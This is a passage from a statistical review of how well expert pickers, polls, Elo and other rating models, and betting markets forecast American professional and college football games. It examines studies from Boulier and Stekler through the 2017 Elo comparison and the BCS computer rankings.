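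The encompassing test checks whether the editor's picks contain information that is missing from power scores and home advantage. It adds his pick to the probit as a variable coded 1 if he picked the higher-ranked team and 0 if he picked its opponent. If his picks do contain such information, the variable's coefficient should be positive and large relative to its standard error. Boulier and Stekler took the approach from a study of English soccer tipsters by David Forrest and Robert Simmons.

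The coefficient on the editor's pick was 0.104, with a standard error of 0.090, so the effect could easily be luck. For visitors with a power score 0.3 higher than the home team's, the fitted equation gives a 53% chance of winning if the editor picked them and 49% if he didn't. A second version of the test, with a home win as the outcome, gave almost the same result. Power scores did clearly add information to the editor's picks, since their coefficient was more than four times its standard error.

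The editor picked the higher-ranked team 75.4% of the time and its opponent in the other 298 games. The published totals imply that he was right in about 142 of the games where he went against the ranking, or 48%, which is about as good as tossing a coin.

Boulier and Stekler also checked the editor's picks for the two local teams, the Giants and the Jets, which a New York editor might be expected to know better. He picked the winner in 54.7% of their 159 games and in 60.5% of the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if local knowledge helped, though the difference could be due to chance. In the encompassing test on the Giants and Jets games alone, the coefficient on his pick was negative but not statistically significant.

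He may still have known something beyond the ratings. The coefficient of 0.104 is so uncertain that, in an evenly balanced game, his choosing one team over the other could have been worth anything from slightly below zero to about 11 percentage points, and 11 points would be valuable information. The test shows only that 1,212 games were not enough to detect any extra knowledge.

### Replacing the editor with a model of himself

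The editor might have had a good method but applied it inconsistently, picking a strong visiting team one week and passing over a similar one the next. A bootstrapping model can test this because it is fitted to an expert's own past forecasts and applies his rule consistently. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, explains that Dawes chose the name because forecasters seem to lift themselves by their own bootstraps.

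Sports teams had already used the method to choose players. Armstrong recalls sitting next to Ed Snider, the owner of the Philadelphia Flyers hockey team, on a flight in the early 1970s. He planned to sell Snider the idea, but Snider told him that the Flyers had already adopted it after hearing that it had worked for the Dallas Cowboys.

Boulier and Stekler fitted a probit model that predicted the editor's picks from the gap in power scores and home advantage, and updated it each week as before. The model was wrong on 38.8% of the 1,122 games and the editor on 40.0%, a difference of about 14 games over seven seasons. The editor did better than the model in four of those seasons.

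Replacing experts with models of their own judgements usually improves accuracy only slightly. Armstrong found that these bootstrapping models were more accurate than the people they imitated in eight of eleven published comparisons, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one, and he judged the gains to be generally substantial. But Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 52 judgement tasks and found that the models raised the correlation between forecast and outcome by an average of only 0.07. The gain for experts was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For novices it was 0.12, and for groups of students who estimated runners' marathon times it was between 0.16 and 0.24.

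There is also a simpler explanation for the editor's case. When Boulier and Stekler fitted his picks over all seven seasons, the equation was

z = −0.1525 + 3.0646 × (gap in power scores) + 0.4337 × (1 if the higher-ranked team is at home, 0 if it is away)

where z now gives the probability that he would pick the higher-ranked team. This equation picks the higher-ranked team whenever it is at home, and also when it is away with a lead of more than 0.05. It is therefore close to the ranking itself, which was wrong on 39.3% of the games. Most of what the bootstrapping model removed was the editor's departures from the ranking, and these had been right only about half of the time.

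The equation for the editor's picks also shows how he weighed home advantage against power scores. Its coefficients can't be compared one by one with those in the equation for results, because probit coefficients are larger when the outcome is easier to predict, and his picks were easier to predict than the games. The ratio of the two coefficients in each equation can be compared. In the results, playing at home instead of away had the same effect as a difference of 0.57 in power scores (0.6268/1.0905). In the editor's picks, it had the same effect as a difference of 0.14 (0.4337/3.0646). Relative to power scores, he gave home advantage about a quarter of the weight that the results justified. Allowing for sampling error in all four coefficients, the true fraction could be as low as an eighth or nearly as high as a half, but it is very unlikely to be one.

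He was too quick to pick good visiting teams. A visiting team became his likely choice once its power score was about 0.05 higher than the home team's, but the results justified picking it only when the gap reached about 0.25. He picked the home team in 54.9% of games, while home teams won 61.1%.

The error had a limited effect on his accuracy because it mattered only in close games. If the visitors' power score is 0.15 higher, the equation for results still gives the home team a 54% chance. A forecaster who picks the visitors in 100 such games will get about nine fewer right than one who picks the home team. The bootstrapping model has the same error because it uses his weights. Armstrong warns that when an expert relies on a wrong rule, a model of the expert will apply that rule more consistently. He recommends fitting a model to actual outcomes wherever these are available, as they always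 are in sport. Here the model fitted to outcomes was wrong on 38.2% of the games, only slightly fewer than the model of the editor.

### How much can one editor prove?

The editor and the ranking disagreed on 298 games, so the comparison between them depends on those games alone. The ranking was right in about 156 and the editor in about 142, a lead of 14. If the two were equally good, luck alone would typically produce a lead of √298, or about 17. The home-team rule's lead over the editor could also be luck. Boulier and Stekler calculate that a forecaster with a true success rate of 61.1% would do as badly as he did about 17% of the time. The market's lead of nearly five percentage points over the home-team rule is much harder to attribute to luck, with a probability of less than 1%.

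The probit model did best of the alternatives to the market and finished 20 games ahead of the editor, but its lead was very unsteady.

| Season | Games | Editor | Probit model | Model of the editor | Betting market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 146 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 59.6% | 63.8% |
| 1995 | 157 | 58.0% | 59.2% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| 1996 | 155 | 63.9% | 61.3% | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| 1997 | 170 | 54.1% | 64.1% | 61.8% | 66.1% |
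| 1998 | 171 | 59.6% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| 1999 | 175 | 60.0% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| 2000 | 148 | 61.5% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 64.4% |
| All | 1,122 | 60.0% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 64.9% |

The model got 32 more games right than the editor in 1997 and 1998, but 12 fewer in the other five seasons combined. Boulier and Stekler found that each method's success rate varied no more between seasons than would be expected by chance, so those two years need no special explanation. But a study of only 1994 to 1996 would have found the editor ahead.

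More games would settle whether this editor was worse than these ratings, but not whether experts in general are, because he is one man and experts differ. *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters* applied Forrest and Simmons's approach to five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne and found that two of them appeared to have useful independent information. If Boulier and Stekler's editor had been like those two, the same test might have led to the opposite conclusion.

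The paper also contains evidence that the editor was not typical. It lists the records of four former players and coaches who picked the winners of NFL games in the seasons from 1996 to 1998. Over the three seasons, Cris Collinsworth was right 67.4% of the time, Nick Buoniconti 65.2%, Len Dawson 64.3% and Jerry Glanville 58.6%. In the part of those seasons that the study covers, the editor was right 59.5% of the time, the higher-ranked team won 61.5% of the games, and the betting favourite won 66.5%. Three of the four commentators had higher success rates than the ratings, and Collinsworth's was about as high as the betting favourite's.

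They were forecasting a slightly different set of games. Their records cover whole seasons, including the opening weeks, before the newspaper had published any power scores. They also seem to include the playoffs, because each man has 251 picks a season. The 1996 season had 240 regular-season games and 12 playoff teams, according to Retro Stat Sports' *1996 NFL Season*, and a 12-team knockout tournament takes 11 games. Playoff games may be easier to predict, since the better team is usually at home, but there are too few of them to explain much. Even if Collinsworth got all 11 right in 1996, excluding them would lower his success rate only from 67.3% to 65.8%.

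The opening weeks could matter more, and they could have been harder or easier to predict. Forecasters have less evidence about the teams in September, but there may also have been more mismatches. Still, Collinsworth led the editor by about 8 points, roughly three times the gap that luck would typically produce between two equally good forecasters over that many games. Part of that lead may come from singling out the best of four, but probably not all of it.

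Boulier and Stekler could not run the encompassing test on the commentators, because the test requires each individual pick and they had only season totals. Nobody can tell from those totals whether Collinsworth had information that the ratings lacked or just gave home advantage its proper weight. Because the betting line was public, a commentator could also have matched the bookmakers' accuracy by picking their favourites.

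Boulier and Stekler write in their summary that the editor's forecasts were inferior to those based on power scores "and even worse than naive forecasts". That is accurate for the seven seasons, but it could be misread as a verdict on experts. In their conclusion, they say that the small sample, conflicting results and narrow differences kept them from deciding between models and experts, and they call for a larger sample of experts. Six years later, with such a sample available, Stekler and colleagues reported that the two were about equally accurate.

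## Do large panels of professional football experts pick winners better than models?

Boulier and Stekler had called for a larger sample of experts, and four years later Song, Boulier and Stekler (2007) provided one in *The comparative accuracy of judgmental and model forecasts of American football games*. The three economists collected about 31,000 forecasts of NFL games from the 2000 and 2001 seasons. Nearly 18,000 of these came from 70 experts, all sports commentators, according to a review by Stekler and colleagues. The rest came from statistical systems that published forecasts on the Internet. An early draft of the review, *Sports Forecasting*, gives the number of systems as 32.

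The experts and the statistical systems each picked the winner about 62% of the time, while the betting favourite won 66% of the games. Against the point spread, both groups were right about 50% of the time, though most of the systems, and the experts on average, did worse than would be expected from random guessing. A bettor who is right 50% of the time loses an average of 50 cents on every $11 bet.

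The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The league had 31 teams at the time and played 248 regular-season games a year, so the 31,000 forecasts cover only about 500 games.

Even so, 500 games are enough to compare the two groups' average success rates fairly precisely. If the share of experts who picked the home team typically differed from the share of systems that did by 15 percentage points, the gap between the average success rates would have a standard error of at most 0.15/√500, or 0.7 percentage points. A true difference of 2 points would probably have shown up, but a difference of 1 point, or two or three games a season, could easily have gone unnoticed.

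The records of individual experts are much less reliable. Of the 70 experts, 48 picked winners and 52 picked against the spread, so 30 must have done both. If the total of 18,000 includes both kinds of pick, the 100 sets of picks covered an average of only about 180 games each, less than one season. At a true success rate of 62%, the standard error over 180 games is 3.6 percentage points.

Stekler and colleagues also report that all but one of the systems picked winners significantly better than chance. That standard is low, since a success rate of about 54.4% over 500 games is enough to pass the usual 5% test against a coin toss. Always picking the home team, which was right 61.1% of the time in Boulier and Stekler's games, would have passed easily.

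### Does agreement make a forecast more reliable?

Song, Boulier and Stekler (2009) examined how often forecasters agreed and whether they were more accurate when they did, in a companion study titled *Measuring consensus in binary forecasts*. They used the picks of 74 experts and 31 systems over two NFL seasons, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

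The correction matters because two forecasters can agree often without sharing any opinion about the teams. Suppose each picks the home team in 60% of games, for unrelated reasons. Both will pick the home team in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of games, and both will pick the visitors in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. They will therefore agree on 52% of games by chance. Kappa compares the agreement beyond that level with the most there could be:

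kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two forecasters agree on 76% of games, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when forecasters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Both groups showed significant agreement, the systems more so than the experts. Agreement rose over the season among the systems but not among the experts, probably because most systems work from the same scores. In September their assumptions about each team differ, but these matter less as results come in. Experts see the same results, but they also respond to injuries, reputations and hunches, which need not bring their picks closer together by December.

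Forecasters picked winners more accurately when they agreed more. This could happen even if nobody had much insight, so it is not necessarily evidence of the wisdom of crowds. Suppose half of the games are mismatches in which everyone picks the stronger team, which wins 75% of the time. In the other half, the teams are even and the picks are divided. Every forecaster will average 62.5%, close to the actual figure for both groups, and the unanimous picks will be right far more often than the divided ones only because those games are easier to predict.

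The results against the point spread support this explanation, because the spread already allows for mismatches and so leaves no easy games for forecasters to agree on. Song and colleagues found that forecasters agreed less when picking against the spread than when picking winners, and that greater agreement did not go with greater accuracy.

A small set of picks from 2025 shows a similar pattern. Bhanpuri, Blair and colleagues (2025), five editors at NFL.com, published their picks before each week's games and kept a running record, with a separate count of "solo" picks, apparently those on which one editor disagreed with the other four. Before week 9, the editors had picked 68% of winners overall but only 13 of 32, or 41%, on solo picks. Against the spread, four of the editors had 23 wins and 22 losses on these picks. The samples are too small to prove anything, since someone tossing a coin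 would get 13 or fewer right out of 32 almost one time in five.

### How an Elo rating works

The 2007 study compared the average expert with the average system. A later comparison used a single well-known model, the Elo ratings that the data-journalism website FiveThirtyEight published for NFL teams. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the method to rate chess players. *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!* (Paine, 2015) describes the football version and reprints the original explanation by Nate Silver, the site's editor.

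Each team has a rating, and the average is about 1500. To forecast a game, the method takes the home team's rating minus the visitors' and adds 65 points for home advantage. If the result is d, then

home team's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Dividing d by 25 gives a forecast of the margin in football points.

After the game, the method changes both ratings according to how surprising the result was:

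new rating = old rating + K × M × (S − E)

Here S is 1 if the team won and 0 if it lost, and E is the chance that the forecast gave it. K sets how fast the ratings change. FiveThirtyEight used 20 for football. A much higher K would make the ratings jump about from week to week, and a much lower one would make them too slow to follow real changes in a team. The multiplier M depends on the margin of victory:

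M = ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a team rated 1600 plays at home against a team rated 1500. The difference d is 100 + 65 = 165, so the home team has a 72% chance of winning and should win by 165/25, or 6.6 points. If it wins by 7, M is ln(8) × 2.2/2.3, or 1.99. The home team's rating then rises by 20 × 1.99 × (1 − 0.72), or about 11, to 1611, and the visitors' rating falls by the same amount, to 1489.

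If the visitors win by 7 instead, M is ln(8) × 2.2/2.1, or 2.18, and they gain 20 × 2.18 × 0.72, or about 31 points. The upset moves the ratings almost three times as far as the expected result. The favourite has a 72% chance of gaining 11 points and a 28% chance of losing 31, so its expected gain and loss roughly balance. They should balance, because a rating that is expected to rise is already too low.

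The logarithm limits the reward for running up the score. A home win by 28 points would have raised the favourite's rating by 18, less than twice as much as a win by 7. The fraction in M is needed because favourites tend to win by more than underdogs do. Without it, the extra credit for large margins would gradually inflate the ratings of good teams.

A least-squares system recalculates every rating from all the season's results, so a September win counts for more if the opponent later turns out to be strong. Elo changes the two teams' ratings once, after the game, and does not revise that change later. A win always raises a team's Elo rating, whereas a narrow win over a weak team can lower its least-squares rating. Between seasons, FiveThirtyEight moved each Elo rating a third of the way back to the average, so a team that finished at 1800 started the next season at about 1700. Harville's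 model similarly pulls its yearly levels back toward the average.

The original NFL version used only final scores, dates and locations. Before the opening game of 2014, it made the Seattle Seahawks 10-point favourites over the Green Bay Packers, while bookmakers favoured them by 6. The difference may have arisen because Aaron Rodgers, the Packers' star quarterback, had returned from an injury. Any football writer would have known this, but the formula could not account for it.

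Silver recommended Elo as a benchmark but warned against betting with it, because in tests on past games it was right only 51% of the time against the spread. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?*, a conference paper on Elo and two similar models, found that all three consistently picked more winners than the home-team rule but were less accurate overall than the betting odds. Elo is therefore a reasonable example of a competent but simple model.

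### Ninety-four experts against Elo in 2017

In *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi correct part of a comparison they published in 2018. The three cognitive scientists had compared the picks of 94 media experts from the website NFL Pickwatch with FiveThirtyEight's Elo forecasts for the 2017 season. The experts had picked all or nearly all of the 256 games.

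A simple majority vote of the experts got 172.5 games right, or 67.4%. Picking the Elo favorite got 164.5 right, or 64.3%. Games without a clear pick count as half right. The experts were evenly split on one game, and Elo gave both teams exactly a 50% chance in five.

Each week, Lee and colleagues also paid 100 people online a dollar each to predict the same games. In an average week, about 18 of them rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the NFL. This group's majority pick also got 172.5 games right, the same as the 94 professionals. Lee and colleagues focused on this group partly because its members' accuracy resembled that of the media experts, and they had not registered the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be repeated in another season.

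The error they later corrected concerned the study's main subject, the "surprisingly popular" method of combining opinions. Each participant picks a winner and estimates how many other people will agree. The method chooses the team with more support than people expected. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, for example, participants expected only 20% to pick the Browns, but 22% did. The method therefore chose the Browns, but the Steelers won.

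The method got 170 games right, slightly fewer than the experts' majority. The initial total was 174, slightly more than the majority, but a coding error had attached the wrong estimates to some of the picks. The error did not affect the totals for the experts' majority or for Elo.

The majority's lead over Elo may have been luck. According to a table in the correction, both were right about 142 games and neither about 64. In the other 50 games, the majority alone was right 30 times and Elo alone 20 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 20% of the time.

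Even that slightly overstates the evidence, because the table counts games without a clear pick as errors. The majority's 30 games may include some of the five that Elo left at 50%. If they include all five, the majority picked correctly and Elo picked wrongly in only 25 games, against up to 20 the other way, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One season therefore cannot settle the question. If the majority's true lead were 8 games a season, and only one side were right in 50 games a season, a study would need about three seasons for an even chance of a statistically significant result and about six for an 80% chance.

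Elo's one clear advantage was that its percentages could be used as probabilities. Lee and colleagues found them very well calibrated. On average Elo gave its favourite about a 67% chance, and it rarely went above 80%. The media experts were often close to unanimous, but by the study's estimate even a unanimous pick, such as 94 votes out of 94, had only about an 80% chance of being right.

### The average expert, the best expert and the majority

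Whether the experts beat Elo in 2017 depends on which expert is meant.

| Forecaster, 2017 season | Games right out of 256 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best media experts | about 180 | 70% |
| Majority of 94 media experts | 172.5 | 67.4% |
| Elo | 164.5 | 64.3% |
| Most individual media experts | 155 to 175 | 61% to 68% |
| Worst media experts | about 150 | 59% |

The average expert was about level with Elo or slightly behind. Elo's total was in the middle of the range for most of the 94 experts, and a separate group of 71 experts averaged about 160 correct picks that season. This agrees with the tie that Song and colleagues found for the 2000 and 2001 seasons. The average expert is the relevant comparison for someone who reads one columnist and has no reason to trust him more than the others.

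The best experts beat Elo by about 15 games, but nobody knew in September who they would be. With 94 people making picks, someone will do very well by luck. Suppose all 94 were equally good, and any two of them disagreed on about 60 games, with each equally likely to be right. Their totals would vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of √(60/2), or 5.5 games. The best of 94 would typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the worst about as far below it. If the average was 165, the totals would range from about 151 to 179, which is almost exactly the range observed.

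The range of the experts' scores is not evidence that some were better than others, but it doesn't prove that they were equally good. It does suggest that any differences in skill were small. If true skill varied with a standard deviation of 3 games a season, then by the shrinkage formula used earlier for team ratings, only 9/(9 + 30), or 23%, of a leader's advantage would be likely to last. An expert who finished 15 games above the average one year, with 180 correct picks, could expect to finish between 3 and 4 games above it the next, with about 168.

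A better test of skill is whether the same people keep winning. Fantasy Nerds' *2025 NFL Picks Accuracy Leaderboard* (2025) lists the most accurate forecaster on the site's panel for each season from 2014 to 2024. Dave Richard won in 2015 and 2016, Jamey Eisenberg in 2017 and 2018, and Matt Bowen in 2020, 2021 and 2024. Doug Burrell shared first place in 2022 and won outright in 2023. If 20 equally good forecasters had competed each year, the chance of four or more back-to-back wins would have been less than 1%.

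That is better evidence of lasting differences than any single season can provide. It isn't conclusive, because the site ranks people by their number of correct picks, so anyone who misses a few weeks has little chance of winning. If only ten people a year competed seriously, four repeats would happen by luck about 4% of the time. Repeat wins also don't show that someone knows more about football than a model captures, because a forecaster who picks the betting favourite nearly every time could finish near the top of such a table year after year.

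The leader of a panel picking against the spread may also just be lucky. Gennaro Filice had the best record of the five NFL.com editors before week 9 of the 2025 season, with 66 correct picks out of 121. That success rate of 54.5% is enough to make a profit, but if five people had picked by tossing coins, the best of them would have got about 67 right on average. The five editors together were right 49% of the time.

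If the best of 94 experts is chosen after the season, a fair comparison would also use the best of the 30 or so published systems, chosen the same way. FiveThirtyEight's Elo was a single model that anyone could have chosen in advance.

The majority vote does not have this problem, because a reader can follow it from the first week without guessing which experts will do well. It also beat at least 75 of the 94 experts whose votes it combined. Individual experts hurt their records by picking upsets, and voting removes much of that damage. If one columnist picks an underdog on a hunch and the other 93 experts don't, his record suffers when he is wrong, but his pick has almost no effect on the vote.

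Even if the majority's lead over Elo is more than luck, it cannot confidently be attributed to expert judgement. The experts could look at the betting line and Elo itself before making their picks, and the study did not compare the vote with the betting favourites.

The study also compared a pool of 94 people with a single formula. A majority vote of many models would be a fairer comparison, although the models would probably gain less from pooling than the experts did. Voting helps only when forecasters make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues found that the models' picks were more alike than the experts'.

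Elo was also a simple model, even by the standards of its publisher, which in 2019 added a version that adjusted for quarterbacks. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work* describes Silver's current model, which rates each team's offence and defence separately and relies heavily on a quarterback rating. A model like that might have accounted for the return of Aaron Rodgers. The five NFL.com editors' 68% record in 2025 doesn't show how experts would do against such a model, because it covers only 120 games and includes no model's picks for comparison.

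## In college sport, do computer ratings predict better than polls and seedings?

American college teams are much harder to rank than professional ones. The top division of college football has 136 teams, and each plays only 12 or 13 games (Feldman, 2026, *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*), so it meets fewer than one in ten of the others. Men's basketball teams play 31 or 32 games, but their top division has 365 teams, so the share is about the same.

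Schedules are also unequal. Teams belong to conferences, which are leagues within the division, and only about 40% of football games are between teams from different conferences. A team that wins 11 of its 12 games in a weak conference may be worse than one that wins eight in a strong conference. The evidence for comparing them comes from the few games between the two conferences.

The winner of a typical college football game is easier to pick than the winner of an NFL game because more college games are mismatches. The average winning margin in college football is about 19 points. The later version of Harville's model picked the winner in 73% of 752 college games in 2017, and the betting line picked 74%. A 70% success rate, which would be excellent in the NFL, is ordinary in college football.

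The better computer ratings seem to predict college games slightly more accurately than the votes of sportswriters, coaches and committees, but the evidence is more limited than for professional football. The voters are also not always trying to predict results.

### What a poll is meant to measure

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has run the best-known football poll since 1936. Each week 60 to 65 journalists rank the 25 teams they consider best. A team gets 25 points for each first place, 24 for each second place and so on down to 1, and the totals determine the ranking. The AP tells its voters to judge "performance, not reputation or preseason speculation", according to *Bayesian Social Learning, Conformity, and Stubbornness* (Stone and Zafar, 2010).

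Voters in the coaches' poll have a stake in the result. Kotchen and Potoski (2011), in *Conflicts of Interest Distort Public Evaluations*, used the poll's ballots to study conflicts of interest. Logan (2010), in *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom*, mentions evidence that coaches favour their own teams, their conferences and their other opponents, and that some don't fill in their own ballots.

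Feldman, who ran a lacrosse ratings website for more than 20 years, distinguishes between ranking teams by which would probably win a game next week and ranking them by how much they have earned with their results so far. In 2022 a committee left Alabama out of the four-team national playoff. Alabama's coach, Nick Saban, objected that he had been told his team would be favoured against three of the four teams chosen. Even if Alabama would have been favoured, the committee may not have made a mistake, because a team can be stronger than its results suggest.

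Voters also tend to swap two teams when the lower one has beaten the team just above it, as Ashburn and Colvert (2006) observe in *A Bayesian Mean-Value Approach with a Self-Consistently Determined Prior Distribution*. This seems fair as a reward but is doubtful as a forecast. They estimate that the weaker team wins about 20% of college games, so a single result is often misleading. A ranking also can't respect every result if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

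A poll is an incomplete forecast because it ranks only 25 teams. It implies that a ranked team should beat an unranked one, but it gives no prediction for a game between two unranked teams. Games between two ranked teams are rare. *Predictability in College Sports* (Gao, Lam and Xia, 2024), a student research poster, counted 551 in football from 2007 to 2018, or about 46 a season.

### How poll voters respond to results

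Poll voters revise their rankings every week, so researchers can check how they use new evidence. Lebovic and Sigelman (2001), in *The forecasting accuracy and determinants of football rankings*, used logistic regression on weekly movements in the AP poll from 1985 to 1995 to estimate a team's chances of moving up after a win. A team was more likely to move up if it had fewer earlier losses, started lower in the ranking, or had just beaten a ranked opponent. It was also more likely to do so if a place had opened higher up or its earlier opponents had risen. Teams climbed gradually after wins and fell much faster after losses.

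Logan tested three popular beliefs about AP poll voters: that they punish an early loss less than a late one, that they reward wins over strong opponents, and that they reward big wins. Using more than 6,000 games played by 25 prominent teams between 1980 and 2004, Logan regressed the weekly change in a team's AP points on the features of its latest game. The results supported none of the three beliefs.

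A team lost about 49 fewer poll points if its defeat came in the tenth week of the poll or later. With about 65 voters, that is equivalent to three in four placing the team one rank higher. A heavy defeat took away about 50 extra points, but winning by a wide margin had no clear effect. An opponent's record made no clear difference after a win. This seems to conflict with Lebovic and Sigelman's finding about ranked opponents, but voters may notice an opponent's ranking more readily than its record.

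The result on late losses suggests that voters are more sensible than is popularly believed. A loss in the second week is half of the season's evidence so far about a team, while a loss in the eleventh is about a tenth, so the later loss should change opinions less. But Logan's regression measures only the immediate drop in ranking. A team that loses in September has two more months to climb back, so losing early could still be better for its final ranking.

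### Testing voters against Bayes' rule

Stone (2008), in *Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25*, calculated how far voters should have moved teams. His standard was Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a voter is 70% sure that a team is elite, and that elite teams lose a certain kind of game 20% of the time and merely good teams lose it 40% of the time. If the team loses, the probability that it is elite becomes

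(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54

If the voter had started out 90% sure, the same calculation would give 82%. The loss lowers the first probability by 16 percentage points but the second by only 8, so a loss should matter less when the earlier evidence was strong.

Stone applied this reasoning to the ballots of 64 AP voters in the first seven weeks of the 2006 season. He treated each voter's final ballot, cast after the season, as the ranking the voter had been trying to predict. For a team at a given rank, he estimated the chances of finishing in each part of the final ranking. He then used past scores to estimate how likely the latest result was for a team of each final rank, updated the chances by Bayes' rule, and reranked the teams.

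The voters overreacted when top teams lost. A top-ten team fell by an average of 6.7 places after a loss, when Bayes' rule justified only 3.4. Teams ranked 11th to 25th fell by an average of 4.0 places, slightly less than the justified 4.7. The voters had better evidence for their top ten than they seemed to realise. A team in a voter's preseason top ten had an expected final rank of 11.5, compared with 25.6 for the voter's next 15 teams. Unranked teams with support from another voter had an expected final rank of 28.9, only slightly worse than those 15.

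Voters also gave teams too much credit for winning at home and too little for winning away, and they paid too little attention to the margin when a team beat a weak opponent. Most computer ratings include both venue and margin. Even against weak opponents, the margin is informative. Teams that would finish in the top six won by 49 points or more in 13.5% of their home games against weak opponents, compared with 4.9% for the best of the unranked teams.

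For 58 of the 64 voters, Stone's formula produced rankings closer to the voter's final ballot than the voter's own weekly rankings were. The difference was statistically significant for 24 of them, and no voter did significantly better than the formula. Stone estimated part of the formula from the same season's ballots, which gave it some advantage.

The combined poll did better than its individual members. Over the first four weeks of the 2004 to 2006 seasons, it ranked teams an average of 6.30 places away from their final positions, practically the same as the formula's average of 6.33.

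Individual voters could have used this, since the combined ranking is public before they vote again. Stone and Zafar examined more than 30,000 rankings from 2006 to 2008 and found that voters learned from one another, but too little. When a team won and the other voters already ranked it higher, a voter should have raised it about three extra places, but the typical voter raised it about half that.

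These tests measure how well voters anticipate their own later opinions rather than how well they predict games. If voters overrate a famous team from August to January, its final ranking will contain the same error, so the test will not detect it.

### Are the lower places in a poll worth anything?

*And After That, Who Knows?* (Nutting, 2011) compared the accuracy of the media and coaches' polls with that of Jeff Sagarin's computer ranking, which uses wins, opponents' strength, home advantage and winning margins, with an adjustment for very large margins. The top places in both polls were informative, but neither poll's order was significantly accurate towards the bottom. Sagarin's ranking was accurate at both ends, though more so at the top.

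The title comes from a 1989 remark by Fred McMane, a sports editor at the news agency UPI, that there were generally five good teams and ten fairly good ones, "and after that, who knows?" Stone's figures support this. In the seventh week of 2006, adjacent teams in a voter's top ten differed by an average of 1.6 places in expected final rank. Among teams ranked 11th to 25th, the lower-ranked of two adjacent teams had a slightly better expected final rank on average, probably by chance.

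Lower-ranked teams are closer in quality, so they are harder to rank by any method. But the computer ranking still separated them to some extent, and Nutting concluded that the polls did not, partly because of imperfect voting. This is the most direct evidence that a computer rating can be better than a poll, and the advantage is mostly among teams that voters have less reason to study closely.

Games between two ranked teams are a harder test for a computer, because voters know these teams best. Gao and colleagues compared the AP poll, Elo ratings and the betting market on 551 such football games and found the market most accurate. The market also beat the poll in 1,026 basketball games. The comparison favoured the market, because neither the poll nor the Elo forecasts allowed for home advantage. The three methods' success rates varied widely from year to year, as they would by luck, because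 a success rate based on a season of 46 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Computers in the Bowl Championship Series

For decades, polls decided the national champion in college football, and the top two teams often did not play each other. The Bowl Championship Series (BCS), which ran from 1998 to 2013, combined polls with computer rankings to choose two teams for a final. In its later form, it used the coaches' poll, the Harris poll and an average of six computer rankings, according to Scientific American's *Statistician Creates Alternate Model for College Football Rankings*.

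The combination did not end the arguments. The AP voters chose a different champion for the 2003 season, and in 2004 three major-conference teams won all their regular-season games, but the final had only two places. *Randomness, uncertainty, and the optimal college football championship tournament size* gives this history and reports that from 2014 a panel of experts replaced the formula and chose four teams for a playoff.

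The BCS was not a fair test of how well computers can predict, because from 2002 its computer rankings could no longer use winning margins, only wins and losses. The rule removed a reason for strong teams to run up the score, but it also discarded information. Ashburn and Colvert point out that a win or loss is one bit of information. The roughly 3,600 games that about 700 college teams at all levels played in 2005 therefore supplied only 450 bytes, about as much as the text of one verse of "The Star-Spangled Banner".

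Accounting for margins of victory improves college forecasts, as it does professional ones. Feldman cites a 2013 comparison by Barrow and colleagues in which least-squares ratings based on score differences were among the most predictive methods. The typical error of Sagarin's margin-based ratings exceeds that of the Las Vegas betting line by less than a point, according to *Randomness, uncertainty, and the optimal college football championship tournament size*.

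A formula that ignores margins of victory can also give unbeaten teams infinite ratings, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and short schedules make unbeaten teams common. One solution, which Ashburn and Colvert attribute to a 2003 paper by Mease, is to use a form of shrinkage, giving every team one extra win and one extra loss against the same imaginary opponent.

The way the BCS chose its computer rankings may have created another problem. Kenneth Massey, whose own ratings were part of the BCS, published a web page that listed ranking systems by how closely they agreed with the average of them all. The BCS used this page as a source when selecting systems. Ashburn and Colvert warned that this tempted designers to adjust their systems towards the average, which could make the systems agree more without making them more accurate.

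They looked for signs of this by counting how often each system ranked a team above one that had beaten it. The systems closest to the average tended to have fewer of these contradictions in 2000, but more by 2005. The change is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a good forecasting system should sometimes rank a team above one that beat it.

### Combining rankings and testing them against the market

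If ranking systems make different mistakes, a combination should predict better than any one of them. Fair and Oster (2007), in *College Football Rankings and Market Efficiency*, tested this. In an earlier version, Fair and Oster (2002), in *Comparing the Predictive Information Content of College Football Rankings*, they explain that they took the method from a 1990 paper by Fair and Shiller. It works like the encompassing test of the New York Times editor's picks, but with several forecasts at once. For two ranking systems, a regression of this kind can take the form

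home margin = h + b₁ × (gap between the teams in system 1) + b₂ × (gap between the teams in system 2) + error

where h is home advantage. If both coefficients are clearly positive, each system contains information that is missing from the other, and the coefficients are the weights that best combine them.

Fair and Oster found that several systems contained useful independent information and that the best-weighted combination was more accurate than any single system. The second result is less impressive if they compared accuracy on the same games they used to estimate the weights. A least-squares combination always fits those games at least as well as any single system, because least squares can give that system all the weight.

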